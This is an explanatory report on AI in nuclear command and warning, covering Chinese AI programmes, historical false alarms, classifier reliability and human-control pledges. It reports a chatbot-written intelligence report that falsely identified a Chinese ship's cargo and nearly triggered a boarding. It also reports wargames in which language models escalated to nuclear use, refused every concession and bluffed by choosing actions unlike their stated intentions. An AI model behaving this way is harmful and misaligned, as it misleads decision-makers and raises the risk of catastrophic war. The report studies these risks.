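Tracking software matters less for silos, which anyone can find in commercial satellite pictures. A country that lost confidence in hiding its mobile launchers might put more missiles in silos, and its leaders would then have more reason to launch before an attack arrived. China's recent silo construction fits this pattern, though no published Chinese document gives that loss of confidence as the reason.

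### China's own AI

Most of what is known about AI in China's nuclear forces comes from technical journals, contracts and press reports. Saalman (2026) collects these sources for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*.

| Use of AI | What Saalman reports |
|---|---|
| Recognising targets and combining data from several radars | A state missile company began work on this as early as 2015 |
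| Predicting a glider's course | The air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on it |
| Detecting cyberattacks | The military reportedly ordered a warning platform in 2020 |
| Guiding DF-26 missiles to moving ships | AI could improve this |
| Helping bomber crews combine sensor data | Two bombers may have some AI |
| Submarine-launched missiles | They do not feature in Chinese discussions of AI |

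Saalman's summary says China has already integrated AI into guidance for the DF-26 and for gliders, but the detailed chapter mostly describes potential uses. The chapter's more cautious wording is better supported. Stanciuc adds that China is testing AI to help its missiles evade defences. Such software would help a retaliatory strike get through, but it wouldn't give Chinese leaders more time to order one.

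None of this shows that China uses AI in launch decisions. Kristensen and Korda assume that all nuclear-armed states still use AI mainly for support work, such as maintenance and training.

Chinese specialists disagree about whether using AI in early warning would make mistakes more or less likely. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. According to Al Bayan, researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned in a 2026 study against adopting AI too hastily in command systems, because its algorithms could amplify false or misleading data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

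China's official position is that people must stay in control, but it seldom specifies what they must control. In a 2021 paper submitted to the United Nations, China said that "relevant weapon systems" must be under human control. It applied this to the decision to use nuclear weapons only in its 2024 joint statement with the United States, and went back to the vaguer phrase in its November 2025 white paper. Saalman takes this as a sign that the position could change, though the white paper does not withdraw the 2024 commitment.

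The Chinese military's newspaper has long maintained that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026) doubts in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that this position will last. Even if it lasts, the position does not specify how much a commander would depend on software to warn of an attack.

### American AI as a reason for Chinese speed

The usual argument is that faster missiles leave leaders less time, so they need AI to cope. In the Chinese studies, the problem starts with American AI, which makes Chinese missiles easier to find. Waiting therefore becomes more dangerous, and China needs faster warning and perhaps AI of its own. According to Al Bayan, researchers at the Academy of Military Science think this could force China's leaders to choose between launching on warning and risking the loss of the whole arsenal. This argument also applies if every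 American missile is an ordinary ballistic one.

The fear also predates the current excitement about AI. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University, which Saalman describes, argued that AI could cause trouble just by weakening an opponent's confidence in its ability to retaliate, for instance by tracking mobile launchers, even if retaliation remained possible. Leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first. The report also argued that AI could help by improving reconnaissance, which could give leaders who distrust each other more reliable information.

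AI probably did not prompt the Chinese buildup, however. Zhang finds that China decided the size of its new force during the military reforms of 2015–16, when its main concern was American weapons and missile defences in general. AI may since have become another reason to build warning satellites and practise rapid launches.

Research papers are also an imperfect guide to what Chinese leaders believe. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* notes that Chinese experts often cite America's lead to justify more spending on military AI, so they have a motive to make American AI sound formidable. But fear of American AI can affect policy even if it is mistaken, and American officers make it easier to believe when they talk about speeding up decisions.

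AI could force leaders to decide quickly even when no missile is in flight. American and Chinese security experts warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving one government minutes to judge whether the other had attacked it, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

Faster warning software would not make Chinese launchers harder to find. The Tsinghua report suggested more direct remedies, including stronger silos, deception and attacks on the enemy's sensors. Stronger silos and convincing decoys would let China wait longer before responding. Attacking sensors could give China less time, because an American officer whose warning satellites suddenly failed might think a nuclear attack had begun.

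## False alarms: what fewer minutes and an AI classifier would change

American officers have several times had to work out within minutes whether a nuclear attack had begun. In 1979 and 1980 they held more than 3,000 Missile Display Conferences, the routine calls in which command centres compare their data, according to Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). They considered fewer than 100 events a year to be possible threats to North America. A handful led to a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders and begins measures to protect the forces. As of 1980, nobody had convened the next level, which includes the president.

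Four false alarms, two American, one Soviet and one Russian, left enough evidence to ask whether half the time would have been sufficient. Blair's timetable for an alarm about land-based missiles allows 16 minutes between the first satellite report and the deadline for a decision, so half would be eight minutes.

### November 1979: a test attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, relayed Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation that a test scenario had got into the live warning display. The false data also appeared at other command centres, so it didn't look like a local fault. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the data had all the signatures of an attack on command centres, bombers and silos.

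Brown wrote that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds, because some sensor data reached them directly. NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites showed no launches. By Brown's account, officers concluded in under six minutes that the warning was false. Slides published by USENIX, a computing association, cite a document collection whose title gives the time as eight minutes, the same figure Blair gave for the two scariest alarms.

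Either figure fits into half the time for land-based missiles, though eight minutes barely does. Both are too long for submarine missiles with a 15-minute flight, which by Blair's figures leave about one minute for a decision.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but its request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured President Carter that new rules had made a repeat impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data entered the system as real twice more the following March. The first time, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Officers recognised both errors quickly, partly because generals were monitoring the tests.

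### June 1980: a 46-cent chip

NORAD tested its lines to the other command centres by constantly sending them a message that gave the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. Early on 3 June 1980, a failing chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 submarine-launched missiles and, eighteen seconds later, 200. Within about two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

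NORAD's own screens never showed the false numbers, because its data arrived by another route, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD gave the all-clear about three minutes after the alarm began, but the alarm lasted another 29 minutes. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed. Twelve minutes after that display first showed missiles, the duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Senate investigators thought the officer called the conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, since all the command posts were already convinced that the data was false.

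Half the time would therefore have been enough to check the sensors but far too little to complete the procedure. Even software that assessed the data instantly would have saved only three of the 32 minutes, unless officers had agreed to stop as soon as it produced a result.

Engineers installed a program to catch the error, but the program missed it when it recurred on 6 June. Strategic Air Command started its aircraft engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but Strategic Air Command took 17 minutes to end its alert.

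Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated this to November 1979, but Podvig connects it with the alarm of 3 June 1980, which better fits the hour and the numbers. If Brzezinski had had much less time to wait, he would probably have woken the president to report an all-out attack.

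### September 1983: sunlight on clouds

The Soviet alarm that Petrov reported as false was probably set off by sunlight reflecting off clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the long path through the atmosphere would absorb reflected sunlight. But shortly before the alarm, near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and a missile field in Montana lined up. High clouds, above much of the absorbing air, could then have reflected sunlight to the satellite. As different clouds caught the light, the number of reported launches rose from one to five.

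The only available estimate of how long the alarms lasted is a rough one from PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, which says each of the four probably lasted less than ten minutes. Petrov relied on his judgement that such a small attack was unlikely. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* says ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

Those radars could give at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that took 30 minutes to arrive. If the missiles had arrived in half the time, Soviet leaders would have had to decide before the radars could show that the satellite warning was false, so Petrov's report would have mattered more. A launch would still have been unlikely, because Soviet plans called for waiting until something exploded before launching.

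### January 1995: a rocket that matched the database

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radars could measure its position and speed but not its size. The first two stages dropped away below the radar horizon. The remaining two moved much like the first and second stages of a Trident, an American submarine missile, and the nosecone came off at a similar height and speed. A Russian computer compared the radar data with its database and identified the rocket as a Trident, according to Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*. Of the four alarms, this one most resembles a classifier's mistake.

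The rocket was heading away from Russia, but it crossed the path that American silo missiles would take to Moscow. A nuclear explosion there could have blinded the radars before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues conclude that satellites reassured Russian leaders by showing no launches from the American missile fields. The Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its arc.

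A Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar detected it, so even the full time might have been too short. A computer can calculate where a rocket will fall soon after its last motor burns out. Faster software might have saved some minutes by doing this sooner, but it could not have ruled out an explosion in flight.

Accounts of the danger differ widely. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) quotes a former CIA official who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Podvig, interviewed for the same article, rated the danger three out of ten and doubted that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin that day. *If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, on the website of a Stanford University research centre, agrees that war was never a possibility, because the Russians had identified the rocket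 before Yeltsin heard of it. Podvig's view is more persuasive because Russia's standard procedure was to wait for explosions, and a single missile would not have triggered a launch.

| Alarm | Cause | Time to resolve | What resolved it | Would half the time have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, November 1979 | Test data on a live display | Under 6 minutes, or 8 | Satellites and radars showed nothing | Yes, for land-based missiles |
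| US, 3 June 1980 | Faulty chip | 3 minutes to the all-clear, 32 to the end | NORAD's sensors showed nothing | For the all-clear only |
| Soviet Union, 1983 | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Probably under 10 minutes | Petrov's judgement, then radar | For Petrov, but not for radar |
| Russia, 1995 | Rocket resembling a Trident | About 10 minutes | Tracking, and satellites showing no launches | Probably not |

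In all four cases, a second source of evidence correctly indicated that there was no attack. According to a 2001 paper for the Cato Institute, satellites reassured leaders in three of the alarms and caused the fourth.

### A simple model of shorter deadlines

Four alarms are too few to show how the risk changes as time gets shorter, but a simple model can illustrate it. Suppose that an alarm that is still open has the same chance of ending in each coming minute. Resolution times then follow an exponential distribution:

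share still open = e^(−t ÷ m)

Here t is the time since the alarm began and m is the average time to resolve one. With an average of 4 minutes, 5 percent of alarms are still unresolved after 12 minutes and 22 percent after 6, so halving the time available more than quadruples the number unresolved.

The numbers are illustrative. Four minutes is a guess, and the well-known alarms probably lasted longer than most. For example, a false display on 28 May 1980, caused by the same fault as the June alarms, vanished after six seconds.

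The table shows the model's results for the flights considered earlier, based on Blair's timings and his three-minute margin. The last column shows the results if software halves the average resolution time.

| Time available after the alarm | Example | Still open, 4-minute average | Still open, 2-minute average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | Ballistic missile from Russia | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 12 minutes | – | 5% | 0.2% |
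| 11 minutes | Glider from Russia | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| 6 minutes | – | 22% | 5% |
| 1 minute | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | 78% | 61% |

A glider cuts warning time by five minutes, which multiplies the share of alarms still unresolved at the deadline by about 3.5. Software that halved every resolution time would more than make up for this. It would help much less with a missile from a nearby submarine, because most alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. A false alarm of this kind occurred in October 1979, when a warning system reported a submarine missile launched off Oregon. Odom later said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

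A fuller model also needs the frequency of alarms. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) estimated the risk from both the frequency and duration of false alarms. At least three alarms led to Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, or about 1.5 a year. At that rate, under the simple model, a serious alarm would still be open at 12 minutes about once every 13 years, and at 6 minutes about once every three years. An open alarm need not lead to a launch, because leaders can choose to wait.

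The exponential assumption probably overstates how much software would help. Some alarms are easy to resolve, like the chip failure, and others are hard, like the Norwegian rocket. Suppose nine in ten alarms take 3 minutes on average and the rest average 13, which keeps the overall average at 4. After 12 minutes, 5.6 percent are still open. If software halves the time for only the easy alarms, 4 percent are still open, nearly all of them hard.

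### What a positive result would mean

A classifier might resolve alarms faster by labelling each alert as an attack or a harmless event. Suppose one alert in 100,000 is a real attack, and the classifier detects 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless events. Among 100,000 alerts, it would almost certainly flag the one attack, but it would also flag about 100 harmless events. A flagged alert would therefore have about a 1 percent chance of being a real attack.

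The assumption that one in 100,000 conferences involves a real attack is pessimistic. At the 1979–80 rate of 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year, that would mean a nuclear attack every 50 to 67 years, and none has happened. If attacks are rarer, a positive result is even less likely to be a real one. The classifier would produce one or two false positives a year, about as many as the serious alarms the American system had in 1979 and 1980. After the chip failure, Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

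A negative result is much more informative. If the assumed accuracy were right, the chance of an attack after a negative result would be about one in 100 million. Such a classifier would therefore be more useful for reassuring officers that no attack is under way than for warning them of one.

The meaning of a positive result also depends on politics. If a crisis made a real attack a hundred times more likely, so that one alert in 1,000 was real, the same result from the same sensor data would mean a 50 percent chance of attack. Somebody would have to estimate that starting probability, and the estimate would affect the answer as much as the classifier did.

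### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a second classifier, working from radar instead of infrared data, has the same accuracy and makes unrelated mistakes. Both would wrongly flag the same harmless event once in a million alerts, or 0.1 times in 100,000. If both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would rise from 1 percent to 91 percent.

This gain disappears quickly if the two systems can fail together. The table shows how to interpret agreement between them when some of the first classifier's false positives come from a fault that also causes a false positive in the second.

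| Share of false positives caused by a common fault | Chance of a real attack when both agree |
|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Both classifiers could share a fault if their training data had the same gap, or if a single computer fed them both, like the one that displayed the test attack in November 1979.

Gliders also make radar less useful for ruling out an attack. If the infrared classifier reports a ballistic attack but a radar with the same accuracy detects nothing, the chance of attack falls back to one in 100,000. If the classifier reports a glider attack and radar would miss half of such attacks, the chance stays at about one in 200 even when radar detects nothing. A false alarm that looked like a few gliders would therefore be much harder to dismiss than the alarm of 1979. An alarm that showed hundreds of missiles would be easier to dismiss,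 since Russia has only about 12 of these gliders.

### Could AI have caught the faults sooner?

AI would probably have helped most in 1995. Norway had sent notice of its launch days ahead, but the notice apparently never reached the radar operators. A Russian newspaper quoted by Russia Matters says the notice gave the place but not the time, which depended on the weather. Software that searched incoming messages for anything matching the radar track could have found the notice within seconds.

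The chip failure should have been easy for a computer to spot, since one command centre's display showed hundreds of missiles and NORAD's showed none. A fixed rule, without machine learning, could have blocked any missile count that no sensor supported, although simple fixes can fail too, as the program installed after 3 June did. The fault-spotting software that Agahi describes would suit this kind of error.

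An AI classifier would have had little training data in 1983. The Soviet Union had brought its satellites into the command system only that year, so engineers had few recordings of sunlight at the equinox. A classifier trained before that September might have made the same mistake as the existing computer, perhaps with high confidence. Forden and colleagues say that Russia had gathered an "enviable database of natural phenomena" by 2000, and a classifier trained on that database might have recognised the reflections.

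Engineers can measure how often a classifier mislabels harmless events because such events are common. If it made no mistakes on 3,000 representative alerts, about two years' worth at the 1979–80 rate, they could be 95 percent confident that its false-positive rate was below 0.1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it missed fewer than 0.1 percent of attacks, they would need to test it on 3,000 real attacks. They have none, so the 99.9 percent detection rate assumed above has to come from simulations. Simulations are also risky, since simulated attacks caused the alarm of November 1979 and both errors the following March.

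Podvig worries less about the technology than about how people respond to it. Officers in 1980 had satellite and radar data showing no attack, but they still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers. Podvig asks what they would have done with an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. In 1980 they could telephone NORAD, where people knew what the sensors had detected. Such a call might not settle the matter if nobody at NORAD knew how the AI had produced its assessment.

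### A false report about a Chinese ship

A language model has already contributed to a false alarm in the American military, though not in nuclear warning. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept it.

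Feng (2026) summarises CNN's account in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, then used AI to turn the findings into a report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

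CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The sources said the false intelligence "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, because boarding a merchant ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. But a forced boarding could have caused a serious crisis with a nuclear-armed country.

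The mistake resembles a fault shared by two sensors. Public information and intercepts could have been used to check each other, but the chatbot merged them into one finding, and readers of the report may have had no easy way to tell them apart. A person caught the error by rechecking the intelligence, and had time to do so because a cargo ship moves slowly and the military could postpone the boarding. A president would have far less time to question a similar report during a missile alarm.

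Such a report could also make officers more likely to believe the next missile alarm. If it raised their initial estimate of the chance of attack from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the same positive result from the classifier would lead them to put that chance at 9 percent instead of 1 percent.

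## Experiments on people and language models deciding under a deadline

People who argue for AI in nuclear command assume that leaders decide badly when they have only minutes, and that AI advice would help. Nobody can test this in a real attack, so researchers have used simulations. Some put volunteers in the president's place or gave them AI advice under a time limit. Others had language models play the leaders.

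### A president in a headset

Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg built a virtual-reality simulation of a missile warning. They called it the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, reports that they collected data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, but does not say how many took part.

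A Guardian journalist tried the simulation that December and described it in *'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021). It begins in the Oval Office, where a siren sounds and an officer leads the president to a lift. In the situation room below, a voice reports with high confidence that Russia has launched 299 missiles, most likely at the silos in the north-west, and that about 2 million Americans will die. A Secret Service officer talks over the briefing about evacuation helicopters, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. With 12 minutes and 44 seconds left on Borger's clock, a general warns that the United States will lose all its silo missiles if the president has not decided when it reaches zero.

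A military aide then lays out three options. The most limited is a strike on Russian silos and major submarine and bomber bases, which would kill 5 to 15 million people. A fuller version would kill 10 to 25 million. The largest, which adds Russia's leaders and war industries, would kill 30 to 45 million.

Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three, and that very few had decided not to respond. A later podcast summary, Riles's *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, puts the share who launched at two-thirds. The team was still collecting data when Kütt spoke, which may explain some of the difference. Weiner (2024) concluded in *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally during an incoming attack.

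That conclusion may be right, but the study cannot show that lack of time was the cause. None of these accounts mentions a group that faced the same attack with a longer deadline. If two-thirds of people would also launch after an hour's thought, extra minutes would not help. Researchers testing this would need roughly 140 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in launches from two-thirds to a half.

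Borger's own experience suggests that lack of time was only part of the difficulty. He took several minutes to remember that the commander-in-chief could have the siren turned off. He asked whether hackers could have faked the warning, and his aides said it was impossible to know. He rejected all three options and ordered a strike on Russia's remaining weapons only after the first missiles had landed, which confirmed the attack. Then he froze for the last few minutes, unable to think of anything else to do. Weiner told him that some participants seemed to pick an option just to end the experience.

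The gap in training between students and presidents may be smaller than it looks. The researchers found no evidence that any president except Jimmy Carter had taken part in realistic drills for this decision. But a president would have more experience of crises and would probably know some of the advisers on the line. Real stakes might also make a president more reluctant to launch, or more afraid of not launching.

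For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited records of participants' actions and follow-up interviews in a public archive, with release delayed until December 2025. The transcripts should help outsiders judge how people reached their decisions.

### The missing fourth option

None of the three sheets on the desk offered the choice not to launch. Weiner later ran a survey experiment to test whether that mattered. More people declined to launch when the list included an explicit "don't launch" option, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Some of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths, apparently because they did not think of refusing, although they could have done so without the listed option.

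Adding options can also push people the other way, because a larger strike can make a smaller one look moderate. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Daniel Post, a former nuclear strike adviser at Strategic Command, used a scenario in which a nuclear strike on Iran would save American troops. When respondents could refuse, kill 100,000 civilians or kill two million, more of them chose to kill 100,000 than when they could only accept or refuse a single strike.

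These were surveys of the American public, and in the Iranian scenario no missile was on its way to the United States, so they don't show how a president would behave with seven minutes left. But they support the concern that software drafting the options could sway a president, because the list of options changed people's choices even without time pressure. Adding "do not launch" to the president's printed sheet would not require software.

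### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn report the largest experiment on whether people trust AI too much in military decisions. They tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants all lived in cities.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy by checking the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds per round. They gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their minds. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The recommendation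 was right or wrong at random. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no recommendation.

How people used the AI depended on what they knew about it. Horowitz and Kahn found that those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A president who had used a chatbot a few times might be among those most likely to trust AI too much.

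Warning officers get far more training. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested whether training helps by giving the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

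| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI-advised rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all easier AI-advised rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The first two rows on wrong advice describe the same behaviour, but the lower figures are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The higher figures are more useful for judging a warning system because they estimate how often people follow wrong advice when they get it.

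Kahn and colleagues interpret the last row as a sign that both groups distrusted good advice, but this is doubtful. If the AI was right in about half the rounds, people kept their answers in nearly nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Many of them were probably already right and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some people may simply have been confident in their first answer.

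The cadets' advantage over the public looks real, but military training may not explain all of it. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, so many of them may have switched their answers because they could not tell what they were looking at. Practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for other differences, which counts against this explanation. The cadets also knew more about AI than the public did, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

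The hypothetical classifier in the false-alarm calculation produced one or two false positives a year. Even at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, an officer would mistake one for a real attack about once every 6 to 12 years. At the public's rate, it would happen every 3 to 6 years. Other officers would still check the report, so these figures only roughly indicate how often the first check might fail.

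Real software would also be right far more often than the AI in the experiment, which could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A nuclear warning system might be right for twenty years before its first serious mistake. The cadets were already nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested.

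Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. Their cases include Army and Navy air defence. Officers can also trust a system too little. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly but the crew rejected the identification, so better software would not have prevented the shootdown unless the crew had trusted it.

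Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. He thinks governments' confidence in their ability to retaliate will matter more for nuclear stability.

### Language models as national leaders

Language models could advise a president as well as sort sensor data, so the kind of advice they would give matters. Two studies from 2024 tested how models respond to conflict. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an American–Chinese crisis scenario and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario strongly affected them.

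Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer test at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

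Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself. The table shows how many of those times it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from the simulated accidents, although the actions it had chosen were already extreme. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Survey respondents became more restrained when told that they could refuse to launch, but no model ever chose any of the eight concessions available on every turn, even when it was losing.

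Twelve of the games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about three times in a thousand. Claude escalated to about the same level with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's opponents often failed to predict the change in its behavior. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat on the turn when the game ended in all-out war.

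The deadlines were set in turns, not minutes, so this result does not show that time pressure makes AI more dangerous. A model could reason as fully on the last turn as on the first, but a side losing on the last turn had no later chance to recover. Payne also notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

The general in the virtual-reality simulation created the same kind of pressure by telling the president to act now or lose the silo missiles. Faster analysis does not relieve this pressure, because the reason to act before the deadline remains no matter how much analysis is done by then.

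The games were also designed to have winners. The models competed for territory, and in some scenarios they were told that the opportunity might not come again. No human leaders played the same games, so it is unclear whether experienced officials would have been more restrained. The language of the prompts may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English, and cites earlier work in which models made different value judgements when prompted in Arabic than in English.

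AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* disputes the relevance of such studies because no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. It expects AI to raise the risk of war in other ways, including arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. The objection is strong against reading the games as a forecast of what an AI commander would do, since nobody in office is proposing one, but weaker against using them to test an adviser. Even if a command post limited a model to summarising reports and checked its output against approved plans, the model might still describe a hesitant opponent as bluffing, and the president would have a minute or so to notice.

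## Rules on human control and ways to gain time without AI

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly backed human control over nuclear weapons or the decision to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (July 2026). The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must now turn this broad principle into "operational safeguards". The promises made so far leave a lot of room for AI and do not give leaders any more time. Giving them more time would take changes to war plans, forces or missile bases.

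### What governments have promised

| Date | Who | Operative wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| December 2024 | US Congress, defence act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" |
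| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems |
| May 2026 | Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, as an American official described it | No major military operation "without a human being involved" |

None of these is a treaty, and they cover different things. The 2022 promise includes "informing" the decision, so it applies to warning and advice. Biden and Xi spoke only about the decision itself, and the passage from Congress concerns what happens after the president decides. The 2022 paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan notes, so it also covers older kinds of automation.

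Nearly 100 countries took part in a September 2024 summit in Seoul that adopted wording similar to that of the 2022 paper, but Fortune (2024) reported that the document was not binding and that China did not sign it. In October 2022 the Pentagon promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In a May 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" but dropped the reference to all actions, which makes it less clear that every important step needs a person.

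The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) goes furthest, demanding human control and oversight of the whole command system. It also urges nuclear-armed states to declare that systems using AI will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Its preamble lists "shortened action and response windows" among the dangers of AI, whereas supporters of AI in nuclear command expect it to give leaders more time.

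Countries at the United Nations voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, although their own policy already promised much of what it demanded. They objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Russia also voted against, arguing that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. China abstained. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, warning that it could lead to "a global governance regime".

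Russia accepts human control as a limit on weapons that use AI, but it opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define it. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with a plan to develop rules by 2028 but no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. Russian opposition had weakened the agreement, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

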